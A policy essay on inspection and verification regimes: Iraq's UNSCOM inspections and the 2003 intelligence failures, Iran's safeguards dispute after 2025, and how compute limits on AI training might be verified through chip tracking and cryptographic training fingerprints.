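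After 1995 UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes. This brought the disputes closer to Saddam, because it led inspectors to the security services and the presidential palaces. Iraq declared the palaces off limits in the autumn of 1997. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated special procedures for them in February 1998, and by April 4 inspectors had entered all eight sites. But in August Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left on December 16, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned until November 2002, a few months before the invasion.

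The inspections did a great deal of good in the meantime. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, reports that a UN panel found in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs" was gone, and that the most serious gaps in knowledge concerned biological weapons. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly assessing their own organisations' work, but the American search after the invasion supports their finding. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the search found that Iraq had no proscribed weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Without inspections, Iraq would probably have kept much of what had survived the Gulf War.

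### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq behaved as if it still had banned weapons, when it had none left, because its leaders saw no way to get the sanctions lifted. If they denied having had a programme, the UN Security Council would not believe them and would keep the sanctions. If they admitted to one, they would prove that their earlier declarations had been false and give the Council a reason to reopen every question it had seemed ready to close.

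Iraqi leaders argued about this in 1995, when inspectors confronted them with evidence of the biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it, since Iraq had already admitted to nearly everything else. Kamel replied that sanctions would then never end, because Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in its declarations about chemical ones, and inspectors would have to check all of those again. As a compromise, Iraq admitted to producing the agents but denied putting them into weapons. Hardly anyone could believe this, since a country has little reason to produce tonnes of a biological agent and never put it into weapons.

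Kamel's prediction was fairly accurate. After his defection forced Iraq to hand over its documents, sceptical governments cited them as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

By then the CIA had long since concluded that Iraq was resisting inspection mainly to keep its options open. It made that judgment in October 1991. Braut-Hegghammer considers it a sensible reading of that summer's events, but says that nobody seriously revisited it later, even though inspectors were privately telling Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that only the accounting remained. The CIA's own 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive has published, faulted its analysts for not looking at events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would. In the passages that Time reprinted, the review adds that knowing someone to be a skilled deceiver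 strongly affects how analysts interpret everything else.

Iraq argued that inspectors found no new weapons after 1995 because none were left. A former UNSCOM inspector, writing in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, thought Iraq had become better at hiding them. If inspectors treat both finding weapons and finding none as evidence of cheating, no inspection can clear a country.

Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting their own people to cooperate. When they finally ordered full disclosure, many subordinates did not comply, and ministers spent hours assuring them that the order was genuine and that refusal would mean war. Some kept valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, to sell them or to wait for a new government. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons. In early 2002 the government considered printing its old weapons declarations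 in the newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would break Iraq's nonproliferation obligations, embarrass its former suppliers and give away details of its missiles. Iraq had no current programme, so Braut-Hegghammer found nobody in the records of that debate who worried about exposing one.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses recordings of Saddam's meetings, argues that this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. American officials kept indicating that the sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions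 with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he eventually chose to do without the inspectors.

The two explanations fit together well. Iraq would have found it worthwhile to confess if it could have trusted an offer of relief, and outsiders could have offered relief more easily if they had been able to trust a confession. The chapter's argument does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Another popular theory is that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Inspectors suggested this as early as 1992 and American investigators repeated it after the invasion, but the chapter reports no new evidence for it in the recordings.

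### Spies among the inspectors

Saddam had another reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so an inspector who learned how it hid documents might also learn how it guarded him. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

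Newspapers began publishing details in January 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the secretary-general had what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but described it as a by-product of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

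In March, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported a more damaging story. UNSCOM had put video cameras in more than 300 factories and laboratories. Its staff collected the tapes by car until March 1996, when it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The United States had lent technicians to build the stations, but they were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages helped American military planners but had very little to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said that the operation's planners had considered the risk that it would discredit arms inspection, but went ahead because they thought it was unlikely to be discovered.

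Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents about a classified operation. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether the commission had known. The United States had already confirmed a separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that listened to the Iraqi units hiding evidence from inspectors. According to an article kept by Global Policy Forum, former inspector Scott Ritter said the inspectors had controlled that operation until the United States took it over in the spring of 1998.

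Iraq had already ended the inspections when the newspaper reports appeared, so the reports cannot have caused that decision. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation look at least partly true. Russia was already calling for the UN to abolish UNSCOM. The review panel advised the UN to hire its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body in December 1999.

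### When a deal can survive inspection

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory from cases like this one. In what they call the transparency-security trade-off, access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that an adversary could use. In their model, country B could build new weapons, and country A wants to prevent it. In a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A gives B more of what B wants in their other disputes.

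Suppose first that A has no inspectors and must rely on spies and satellites. The deal holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with the present one (between 0 and 1) |
| λ | The chance that B succeeds in arming during one period of trying |
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
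| S | The surplus: what both countries together gain from having a deal rather than an arms race, a war or some other costly outcome |
| k | What one period of trying costs B |
| W | What B can expect in future once it has the new weapons |
| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has them |

The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating. The surplus S is the most A can offer B as a reward. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because A then finds out at once, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is what B stands to gain, which is the improvement from V to W multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying.

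As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.05 and W − V = 6. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is then −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.52. If A detects 20 percent of attempts, the left side is 0.95 × 0.28 × 2 = 0.532, so B is slightly better off keeping its promise. If A detects only 10 percent, the left side falls to 0.361 and B cheats. A needs to detect only about 19 percent of attempts to deter B, so its monitoring can miss most of them and still work.

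If spies and satellites detect only 10 percent, B has to admit inspectors to make the deal work. But they may also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Let G be the amount by which this knowledge raises what A could expect from a conflict, above what A would get with no deal at all. Coe and Vaynman's second condition then comes down to

G ≤ S + k/δ − λ(W − V)

With the same numbers, the ceiling is 2 + 0.05 − 0.6, or about 1.45. A deal can include inspections that improve A's prospects by 1, but not inspections that improve them by 2, even if those would catch every violation. With an improvement of 2, A would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. B can foresee this and keeps the inspectors out.

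The two conditions conflict because access usually raises τ and G together. In Iraq, the palaces and the Special Security Office were among the places where inspectors most needed to look, and also where a hostile government could learn most about how to kill or overthrow Saddam. If G passes its ceiling before τ is high enough, no level of inspection meets both conditions. The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying.

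Coe and Vaynman add in their appendix that a country may refuse inspection even when everyone already knows what it is building, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Refusal is therefore poor evidence of a hidden programme, though American officials mostly took it as a sign of one.

The model fits Iraq less well in two respects. It assumes that both governments know everything about each other except whether B is secretly arming, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that Washington was largely unaware of how much inspections frightened Saddam. It also leaves out false alarms, on the grounds that a modest number would only make deals somewhat harder, but in Iraq the false alarm was the error that mattered most. Coe and Vaynman also believe that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States and prevented the war, while *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes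 that by 2003 Saddam could have done nothing to avoid an invasion. If the chapter is right, a solution to the trade-off would have had to come in the early 1990s to prevent the war.

### Iran since June 2025

The same problem is now sharper in Iran, because Israel and the United States bombed sites that were under IAEA safeguards. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

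Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that when the attacks started, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Enriching it further to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer is a short technical step, and would yield enough for about ten bombs. As of late 2026, nobody outside Iran has verified where this uranium is. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, the only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

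In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law and demanded guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. Its officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack with its critical reports, and some accused it of passing information to Israel. They also argue that the normal inspection rules were not written for sites that another country has bombed, so Iran and the agency must first agree on new ones. The war in 2026 has not made Iran's fears easier to dismiss.

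The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on November 19 that Iran was "stonewalling". They cited the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, who has repeatedly said that inspectors are ready to go and that no technical obstacle keeps them out. They also complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium for a year and a half, which means inspectors can no longer follow the material from one check to the next. UNSCOM's auditors had a similar difficulty, which gets worse with time because even an honest account becomes harder to confirm.

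The Western reply is correct about the technical side but does not answer the fear of another attack. If Iran shows inspectors where the uranium is and the information leaks, an attacker would know where to strike. No public evidence shows that inspectors' data was used to target the 2025 strikes, and the locations of the main plants were well known. But Iran still has a duty under the NPT to account for the material, and it would also keep silent if it meant to build a weapon. Outsiders cannot tell from Iran's refusal whether it fears an attack or wants a weapon, and both may well be true.

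In 2019, Coe and Vaynman used the trade-off to explain the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where visits might have revealed targets for a future war. This relied on the assumption that nuclear plants were fairly safe to show to outsiders. Governments have less reason to assume that since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

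### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

If the United States and China agreed not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of compute, an inspector sent to a data centre would need to know how many chips it had and what they had been used for. The number of chips would reveal a little about a country's industrial strength. Checking their use directly, by reading logs and code, would reveal far more, and could disclose a company's training methods, its customers' data and any work it did for the armed forces or intelligence services. A tour of the building could also help someone plan to sabotage it.

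AI also poses a difficulty that nuclear inspectors did not face to the same extent. An inspector who copies a trained model leaves with the model itself, whereas looking at a centrifuge does not give an inspector a centrifuge. G could therefore be very large.

Some limits would need much less access. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so those limits would have required inspectors. Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

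Very large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. They take a long time to build, they need an enormous supply of power, and satellites can see them. It is harder to tell what their chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's records, much as aircraft can serve military or civilian purposes. An agreement on the number and size of data centres therefore looks easier to verify than one on what happens inside them.

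But an agreement that is easier to verify might do more economic damage. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the civilian economy would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries. A strict cap on all large data centres would have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

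Daley argued in August 2026 that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, and the second condition above shows one way this could happen. Suppose that a new sensor raises the chance of detecting a violation from 60 to 90 percent, but also reads enough of the chips' activity to raise G from 1 to 2. With the earlier numbers, a deal would be possible with the old sensor but not with the new one. The two governments could in theory keep using the old sensor, but once the better one exists, politicians on one side may refuse to sign without it while those on the other refuse to accept it.

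### The dispute over chip tracking

China and the United States have already had a small version of this argument. In May 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make exported AI chips able to confirm their location, so that officials could detect chips in countries not allowed to have them. One way to do this is for a server in a known place to send the chip a message and measure how long it takes to receive a reply signed with the chip's secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

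This check doesn't require any knowledge of what the chip is computing. But on July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip carried security risks. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, to stay within American export limits. The regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and asked about "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly against building backdoors or remote off-switches into chips, because hackers could use them too.

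Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and China had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The regulator's worry was still plausible, because a buyer can see that a chip answers location requests but would find it very hard to establish that the chip does nothing else. Iraq had agreed to the relay stations because they carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and if Gellman's sources were right, the same stations were also used to eavesdrop on its army.

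Tracking may therefore do some damage even if the chips have no hidden functions. Chinese companies that distrust American chips have another reason to replace them, and if they do, the United States loses both the sales and the tracking information. Nobody has measured how much of China's move towards its own chips comes from such distrust. American export limits and China's industrial policy also encourage the move, probably more strongly.

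### Separating the proof from the secrets

The best answer to the trade-off is to design inspections that reveal less. American and Soviet negotiators did this for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, the United States proposed close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing details of the permitted ones. Both sides signed knowing that some violations might go undetected.

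*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that purpose-built hardware and privacy-preserving checks could do something similar for AI. One design of this kind would work as follows:

1. While a model is training, the hardware regularly records a cryptographic fingerprint of the work. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but from which nobody can reconstruct the data.
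2. The inspectors later pick some of the recorded stretches at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches with the developer's own data and compares the fingerprints.
4. It reports only whether they match and whether the training stayed within the agreed limit. The inspectors never see the model.

The inspectors do not have to repeat the whole training run. If 5 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's result that monitoring never has to be perfect.

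The arrangement then depends on both countries trusting the sealed computer. If American engineers build it alone, China has the same reason to suspect it that Iraq had to suspect the relay stations, and the United States would have the same reason to suspect a Chinese one. The two countries could design it together, manufacture many copies and let each side take apart a random selection before using the rest. They could also give the job to an international body, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party only helps if both sides trust it to report what it finds and to keep spies out, and UNSCOM failed to keep spies out. The design is plausible, but no pair of rival governments has yet relied on such a system to check an AI agreement.

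Several of the conditions that ruined the Iraqi inspections would be weaker in an AI agreement between great powers. Neither the United States nor China could expect to use data centre inspections to overthrow the other's government. No AI treaty exists yet, so neither country has been caught breaking one, whereas Iraq had a history of false declarations. But commercial and military secrets would be a bigger problem than in Iraq, and so would doubts about the reward. A country that limits its AI in exchange for access to chips will want to know who decides whether it has complied, and it will have little confidence in a vote among its rivals.

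Inspection is easier within one country. American companies may fear that an evaluator proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act will later work for a competitor, or that hackers will steal the evaluators' notes, but they have no reason to fear that the evaluators would be choosing targets for an air strike. Ordinary rules on confidentiality and changing jobs can reduce the risks they do face, and a company that thinks officials have misused its secrets can sue.

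Of Iraq's problems with inspections, missing records would be the easiest to avoid repeating. By the time Iraq wanted to prove that it had destroyed its weapons, it had also destroyed much of the evidence. AI developers could save sealed fingerprints of their large training runs now, before any treaty requires it, without showing them to anyone. If a company deletes its logs to protect its trade secrets, in a few years it may be unable to prove what it did not train.

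## The 2003 Iraq war and action on mistaken threat claims

Inspectors had been back in Iraq for less than four months when the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded on March 20, 2003. The invaders said they had to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. This was a preventive war, meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive war, which responds to an imminent attack, is much easier to justify legally. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* accused the Bush administration of presenting a preventive war as a pre-emptive one, and warned that intelligence had proved too inaccurate to justify attacking without an imminent threat.

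### From an underestimate to an overestimate

American intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2002 partly because they had underestimated its nuclear program before the Gulf War. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways to enrich uranium and "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential panel, this discovery shaped the agencies' work for the next decade, and by 2002 analysts were afraid of being surprised again.

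The intelligence agencies had little evidence about Iraq's nuclear program. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. In December 2000, two years after inspectors had left, they still saw no sign that it had taken major steps.

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in artillery rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought rockets were the likelier use. The army's specialists in conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which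 made the CIA more confident. Its analysts had built what the commission called "a theory that almost could not be disproved", and when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they called the explanation a cover story.

The agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. They believed that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding a nuclear programme that could produce a bomb within the decade. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment.

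That majority was weaker than it looked, because the agencies in it agreed on the conclusion but doubted one another's reasons. Most of them found the tubes compelling. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. No other agency gave those reports much weight. A policymaker who only counted votes would have missed this disagreement.

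The main report about African uranium came from a foreign intelligence service and concerned a plan by Niger to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. President Bush used the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003, citing the British government. The documents behind the Niger report were forgeries, and the American agencies withdrew the report a few months after the estimate.

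Nearly all the agencies' information about the alleged mobile biological plants came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defence Department officials passed on his reports without vetting him properly, and CIA analysts trusted him because his story fitted what they already believed. Serious doubts about him spread inside the agencies after October, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove doubtful claims from his upcoming speech to the UN Security Council. Powell described the mobile plants in that speech on February 5, 2003, and also drew on a second source whom the intelligence agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

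### What the inspectors found

The IAEA's inspectors examined the tubes and agreed with the Energy Department that they were probably for rockets. On March 7, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the Niger documents were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was more cautious. His teams had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had still not accounted for weapons it once had. He thought the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began on March 20.

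After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no attempt since 1991 to restore the ability to make nuclear weapons. The aluminum tubes Iraq had sought were for rockets, though American analysts had taken their unusually strict specifications as a sign of centrifuges. The survey group found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly because they feared a demanding boss.

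How far should months of finding nothing have changed anyone's mind? Bayes' rule gives an answer. Let p be the probability someone gives to the weapons before the search, and d the chance that the search would find them if they existed. If it finds nothing, the new probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Someone who starts out 90 percent confident that Iraq has weapons, and thinks the search would find them 70 percent of the time, should be 73 percent confident (0.27 / 0.37) after the search finds nothing. If the search would find them 95 percent of the time, confidence should fall to 31 percent (0.045 / 0.145). If Iraq is so good at hiding weapons that the search could never find them, confidence should stay at 90 percent.

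People who dismissed the inspections because Iraq was a master of concealment were in effect setting d, the chance that a search would find weapons if they existed, close to zero. That was more reasonable for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, because Iraq could have buried chemical shells almost anywhere, while enriching uranium takes buildings, power and imported machinery. The inspections should therefore have reduced fears of an Iraqi bomb much more than fears of chemical weapons. A second search with a 70 percent chance of success would have lowered the probability that Iraq had weapons from 73 percent to 45 percent, provided that weapons missed by the first search were no more likely than others to escape the second.

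### Four inquiries

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported on the failure in 2004 and again in 2008. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired the presidential panel, the WMD Commission (2005). In Britain, Lord Butler led the Committee of Privy Counsellors that wrote the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), and Sir John Chilcot led a much longer inquiry that reported in 2016.

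| Inquiry | Error | Pressure on analysts | Presentation to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | The evidence did not support most of the main judgments in the October estimate | None found | Many claims about weapons matched the intelligence of the time; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not |
| Butler | Much of the intelligence came from sources that proved unreliable or doubtful | No deliberate distortion found | The government's dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, and left out warnings about its limits |
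| Silberman-Robb | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments | None found | Outside its brief |
| Chilcot | Nobody challenged flawed assessments | No improper influence on the dossier found | Ministers described the threat with unjustified certainty |

Silberman said that the president's order had not directed the panel to examine how policymakers used the intelligence (Voice of America, 2005). Critics also doubted the official findings about pressure on analysts. Cirincione (2005) noted that the panel's own report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) objected to the Senate's finding because intelligence reporting on Iraq had shifted dramatically during 2002. Analysts can work out which conclusions are welcome without being given an order. But the CIA had settled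 on its view of the tubes in 2001, before the political campaign for war, and foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

There is less doubt about how the British government presented the intelligence. An annex to Butler's report sets the secret assessments beside the government's public claims. In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that there was "very little intelligence" on an Iraqi nuclear programme, though it judged that one existed. In September, Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament that the intelligence picture of Iraq's weapons was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Blair could mislead his listeners without inventing anything, because he left out the doubts.

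### Fear, ambition or calculation

Before 2002, most American officials and experts thought that the United States could deter Saddam as it deterred other dictators. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be "unusable" because using them would lead to the country's destruction. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, describes how the administration then recast Saddam as a madman who would risk everything to kill Americans. But in the October estimate, the agencies thought an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely.

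Kaufmann offers four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions, apply a stricter standard to reassuring evidence than to alarming evidence, or argue in a circle. The administration argued in a circle when it used Saddam's hostility as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of hostility. Kaufmann argues that public debate failed to correct these claims because the White House controlled the release of intelligence, could frame the issue, and had more authority than its critics, while the press and the opposition were weak. The shock of September 11, 2001 weakened debate further, but the other causes are permanent features of American politics.

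Kaufmann also wrote that the exaggerations did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. Later inquiries show that he was wrong about the weapons, because the agencies believed their own mistaken reports. He was closer to right about al-Qaeda and Saddam's supposed recklessness, where officials went well beyond what the agencies had told them.

Historians still disagree about what the administration wanted. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sorts them into two schools. The "security" school holds that Bush and his advisers, frightened by September 11, sincerely saw Iraq as a threat they could no longer tolerate. The "hegemony" school holds that they wanted above all to preserve American dominance and used Iraq's alleged weapons as a pretext. On the day of the attacks, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said the United States needed to bomb something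 besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong".

Both schools have a weak point. If the administration mainly feared weapons and terrorism, it is hard to explain why it chose Iraq over North Korea, whose nuclear programme was more advanced, or Iran, which sponsored more terrorism. A desire for dominance, if that was the main motive, does not easily account for why the war came in 2003 and not in 1998. Stieb suggests that hegemony may explain the choice of Iraq, while security may explain the timing. The motive matters for designing controls because better evidence might have stopped a government that was afraid, but one looking for a pretext would probably have found another.

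A third explanation is that a country can rationally attack because of a mistaken threat claim, without panic or a pretext. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models one country that can secretly invest in weapons and another that can attack to prevent it. If the second country could see every investment, the threat of attack would deter the first and there would be peace. Because it cannot, it may attack without conclusive evidence, for fear that the first will finish a bomb undetected. In the model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target countries that are not arming.

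A simplified calculation shows why. Attacking pays if

p × e × L > c

where p is the chance that the rival is arming, e the chance that a war would stop it, L the loss if it succeeds, and c the cost of the war. Suppose L is 100 and c is 5. If war is certain to work, an attack pays as soon as p passes 5 percent, and a government that attacks at that level will be wrong 19 times out of 20. If war works only half the time, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

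In the example, a government that put c, the expected toll of a war, at 50 would need to be at least 50 percent sure of the threat before attacking. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) applies this reasoning to North Korea, where c was too high because the North could have done terrible damage to South Korea in reply to an attack. For Iraq, c looked low. The political scientist David Lake replied that the administration had badly misjudged c, since it ignored the difficulty of governing Iraq afterwards. He also doubted that uncertainty drove the decision, because the administration was convinced that the weapons existed. Debs and Monteiro did not endorse the war, and they opposed attacking Iran, where they expected a strike to take a heavy toll and achieve little.

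### The dead, and whose account they belong to

Researchers have estimated deaths from the war in different ways. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, counts civilian deaths that news reports, hospitals and morgues have documented. The Iraqi government and the World Health Organization ran a large household survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey, in 2006 and 2007. Amy Hagopian and colleagues ran a smaller household survey in 2011 to compare death rates before and after the invasion, and published the results in 2013.

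| Source | Basis | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Documented cases | Violent deaths of civilians | March 2003 – March 2013 | About 112,000–122,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households | All violent deaths | March 2003 – June 2006 | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | About 2,000 households | All deaths above the pre-war rate | March 2003 – June 2011 | 405,000 (48,000–751,000) |

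The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and different kinds of death. Iraq Body Count misses deaths that nobody recorded. The 2011 survey includes people who died because hospitals and water supplies failed, but its range is very wide, and its estimate depends on the assumption that the pre-war death rate would have continued without the war. All three central figures exceed 100,000.

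Whether these deaths count as a harm of the control regime depends on what would have happened without it. The regime provided grounds for war by requiring Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, which Iraq could no longer do after secretly destroying its weapons. The American and British governments also built their legal case on Iraq's breaches of Security Council resolutions. But the Council never authorised the invasion, and the invading governments overrode the regime's own inspectors. Without the inspections of the 1990s, Iraq would probably have kept some of its weapons, and Washington would have had a better argument for war after September 11.

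The war was therefore mainly a misuse of the regime. But the regime was easy to misuse, because no impartial body could make a binding finding that Iraq was in compliance, and nothing in practice stopped a powerful member from enforcing the rules on its own judgment.

### The grounds for war with Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". He said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after the strikes of June 2025 and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States (Dunlop, 2026, *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran*).

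Other officials gave other reasons, which Kellman and Amiri (2026) collected for the Associated Press in *Former Trump official on White House's 'challenge' with standard practice of agreeing*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield for later nuclear blackmail. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Israel was about to attack anyway and Iran would have retaliated against American forces. Trump denied that Israel had forced him to act.

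Parts of the administration's case were solid. Iran still had its near-weapons-grade uranium and was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. American officials believed it was making 100 missiles a month, so if Hegseth was right about the shield, a later attack would have brought heavier losses.

The IAEA's statements did not support the claim of an imminent nuclear threat. On March 2 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". Asked the next day whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, he said no. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), which quotes both statements, adds that satellite images showed no sign of enrichment at the two main plants. Grossi's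 teams could not enter the bombed sites, so seeing nothing there was weak evidence against a weapons program, but it was somewhat stronger evidence against a large rebuilding effort, which satellites might have spotted.

Critics also disputed the missile claim and the need to act immediately. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated in 2025 that Iran had no missiles able to reach the United States and might need until 2035 to build 60 of them. In private briefings, administration officials told congressional staff that they had no intelligence of a planned Iranian first strike. The day before the attack, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between the two governments, said Iran had agreed to stop stockpiling enriched uranium. Technical talks were due the following week. American officials said afterwards that Iran had not been serious.

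Unlike Iraq's weapons, Iran's uranium was real; the dispute was over what Iran meant to do with it and how soon. A less reassuring difference is that officials who wanted war in 2002 could cite a formal estimate by their own intelligence agencies, whereas in 2026 the published assessments pointed against the most urgent claims and the war went ahead anyway. Better intelligence, the aim of the Silberman-Robb panel's 74 recommendations, cannot restrain a government that is prepared to act without it.

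### A shock and a ready plan

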